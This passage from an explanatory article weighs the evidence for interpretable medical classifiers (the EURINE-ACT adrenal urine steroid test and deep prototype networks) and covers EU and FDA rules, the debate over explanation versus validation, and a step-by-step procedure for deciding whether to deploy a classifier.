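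The trial also could not show whether the test improves treatment. Of the 563 patients who had surgery, 245 had tumours that did not need removing. Some of them might have avoided an operation if their doctors had known the urine result, but finding out would require a trial in which doctors act on the result.

### From the trial to routine use

Laboratories moved to offer tests before the trial was published. The University of Birmingham announced in 2016 that AltaBioscience would sell the steroid test under an exclusive licence. A different test, Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Adrenal Mass Panel, 24 Hour, Urine*, became available in January 2020, eight months before the trial's publication.

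The Mayo test measures 25 steroids, so the accuracy figures from EURINE-ACT don't apply to it. It handles the base rate better than a fixed risk label does. According to Mayo Clinic Laboratories, an algorithm first estimates the probability of cancer from the patient's age and sex, the tumour's size and density, how doctors found it and whether it produces excess hormones, then adds the steroid results. The report gives a separate probability for other cancers, with a warning that this may be less accurate. The laboratory also warns doctors not to base a diagnosis or treatment on the test alone.

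*Serum steroid profiling in the diagnosis of adrenocortical carcinoma* (Yu, Athimulam and colleagues, 2024) notes that clinical guidelines now suggest urine steroid profiling when a scan leaves the diagnosis open, but that few hospitals can order it. The study therefore examined blood markers as an alternative. Mayo Clinic's *Metabolic steroid profiling improves detection of adrenocortical carcinoma in indeterminate adrenal masses* (2026) reports that the clinic's doctors routinely use the urine test for unclear adrenal masses. A result that points to cancer may lead the surgeon to choose open surgery, and a reassuring one may allow a smaller operation. A false alarm can therefore lead to a bigger operation than the patient needs.

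### The record of deep prototype networks

No evidence comparable to this trial supports deep prototype networks. Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers and list "safety and use in practice" as one of four groups of open problems. This group includes biased training data, deliberate attacks, shortcuts, displays that users find hard to read, and a lack of work with experts in the field. They found papers that tackled parts of the other three groups, but none that addressed this one.

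The survey may have missed trials, because it included only papers that cite ProtoPNet and appeared in 17 selected venues, none of which is a clinical journal. But the clinical studies with the most relevant results were not trials either. The clinicians in the EEG and ultrasound studies worked from saved recordings and images, and neither study tested the network on patients as they arrived or followed what happened to them. The newborn system from Tehran, which compares whole cases, has gone further and been tested in a small hospital trial.

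Image size is another obstacle. Elhadri and colleagues point out that most encoders were trained on images 224 pixels wide, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels and a microscope slide can have billions. Shrinking the image may erase the detail that the doctor is looking for, and then no prototype can match it.

There is even less evidence from outside medicine. Case-based reasoning has some history in industry. In 1999, Anil Varma and Nicholas Roddy described a system at General Electric that diagnosed locomotive faults by finding similar past ones. The survey gives medicine and finance as examples of fields where researchers have applied deep prototype networks, but mentions driving only as a field where machine learning carries high stakes. Anyone planning to use such a network in a car or to monitor an industrial plant should assume that there is no safety record to rely on.

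### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", describe any information the system can provide to help explain its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to override it and must be aware that people tend to rely too much on machines.

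An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act as passed in 2024 put medical devices that need an outside safety assessment in the second group. The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, but only for listed uses and not, for example, for the safety systems of a power grid.

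In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators issued principles for transparent medical AI. They ask makers to communicate a device's purpose, development and performance and, when available, its logic. In their earlier principles, from 2021, the same regulators stressed the performance of the person and the AI as a team, which the tests with clinicians measure.

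In the US, an explanation can also affect whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for the advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a prototype network for X-rays is not exempt even if it displays its prototypes.

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's principles require an inherently interpretable model. A black-box model with good documentation and test results can meet them, while a prototype network with a misplaced box might not give users a sound way to interpret its output. Regulatory approval and interpretability also don't always go together in practice. The FDA cleared Prosigna, which compares tumours with stored averages, but it has not cleared or approved the Mayo adrenal test, according to Rush Lab's *Adrenal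 Mass Panel, 24 Hour, Urine*. US laboratories can generally offer tests they develop themselves without FDA review, and in March 2025 a federal court struck down the agency's attempt to change this.

### The dispute over explanation and validation

Rudin wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions wherever they perform as well as black boxes. Other researchers think demanding explanations is a mistake. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap may highlight the right part of an X-ray without showing which feature the model used there. The doctor has to guess, and may assume the model used the same feature a doctor would have. Ghassemi and her colleagues thought explanations could help developers find faults, but wanted trust in a model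 to be based on thorough validation. Alex John London made the related point in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective.

Sandeep Reddy replied in the same journal in 2022, defending explainability as part of what makes medical AI trustworthy. Supporters of Rudin's position reply more specifically that the criticism applies to explanations added afterwards, not to models with built-in explanations. This answer works for a short table of steroids but much less well for ProtoPNet. A box around part of an image also shows which area the model used but not what it detected there, and the box may even be in the wrong place.

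A better reply is that validation covers only the conditions tested. The PIP-Net for skin lesions did well on an ordinary test despite relying on coloured patches, and a reviewer could have spotted those patches among its prototypes. Ghassemi and her co-authors could accept this, since finding faults is the use they allow for explanations. Measuring how much the reliance on patches harmed the model's predictions still took a validation test, with patches pasted into the pictures.

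Whether the person making the decision needs an explanation each time is still disputed. When the inputs are readable, an explanation can help people catch data-entry errors. If a nurse enters a birth weight of 350 grams instead of 3,500, even a validated model will receive the wrong number, but someone who sees the baby beside the closest stored case may notice the error. For images, the evidence favours Ghassemi's position. Adding prototypes to the fetal-age estimates brought no reliable improvement, and people in the HIVE study believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. Validation should therefore be the condition for use, and builders who claim that explanations make a system safer should have to test that claim too.

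### A decision procedure

1. Before comparing models, write down which error is the dangerous one, who will act on the result and what happens today without a classifier. Set the highest rate of dangerous errors that the people responsible will accept, and the number of referrals that staff can handle.

2. Train a strong black box and a simple model on the same data, and compare how many dangerous cases each one misses. Overall accuracy can hide the difference.

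3. Fix the model and its cut-offs, then test it on consecutive cases from the places that will use it. Count the dangerous cases, because they determine how much the test can prove. Even with 98 cancers, the share that the urine test flagged as high-risk could plausibly lie anywhere from 76% to 91%. If a classifier misses none of n dangerous cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% takes roughly 300 such cases without a miss.

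4. Work out what each result means at the local base rate, and print that probability instead of a label such as "moderate risk".

5. Include dangerous cases of kinds that have no prototype, and count how many the classifier calls harmless.

6. Test whether the explanations are faithful and whether they help the intended users. If they fail, take them off the display and judge the classifier as a black box, which may still be good enough.

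7. Run the classifier alongside normal practice without showing anyone its results. If it does well, let people use it in a controlled study and measure their decisions.

| Decision | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Use | Dangerous errors stay within the limit even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. People decide at least as well with the classifier as without it, and no available alternative is clearly safer. |
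| Use with referral | The same is true of the cases that the classifier accepts. It refuses most unfamiliar cases or another test catches them, and staff have time to examine the referrals properly. |
| Reject in favour of another model | Another model misses fewer dangerous cases, and the explanations have no measured benefit that makes up for it. Or a shortcut survives every attempt at repair. |

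If the evidence is missing, the classifier should stay in research until someone collects it. The mammography network IAIA-BL, for example, predicted cancer slightly less well than a plain network, and nobody has shown that radiologists do better with its explanations. If they don't, the plain network would be the better candidate.

The adrenal test in EURINE-ACT comes closest to "use with referral". A patient in the combined test's top group can go to surgery sooner, one in the middle group needs individual review, and the scan guards against missing cancers for which the classifier has no prototype. This judgement applies to specialist centres like those in the trial. The test still lacks the last step of the procedure, a study of what doctors do with the results.

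Any approval should name the changes that cancel it, such as a new encoder, a new scanner or a different mix of patients. When the adrenal researchers switched to a faster steroid measurement, they retrained the classifier on samples measured the new way before starting the trial. The approval should also set an error rate at which use stops, and name the person with the authority to stop it.
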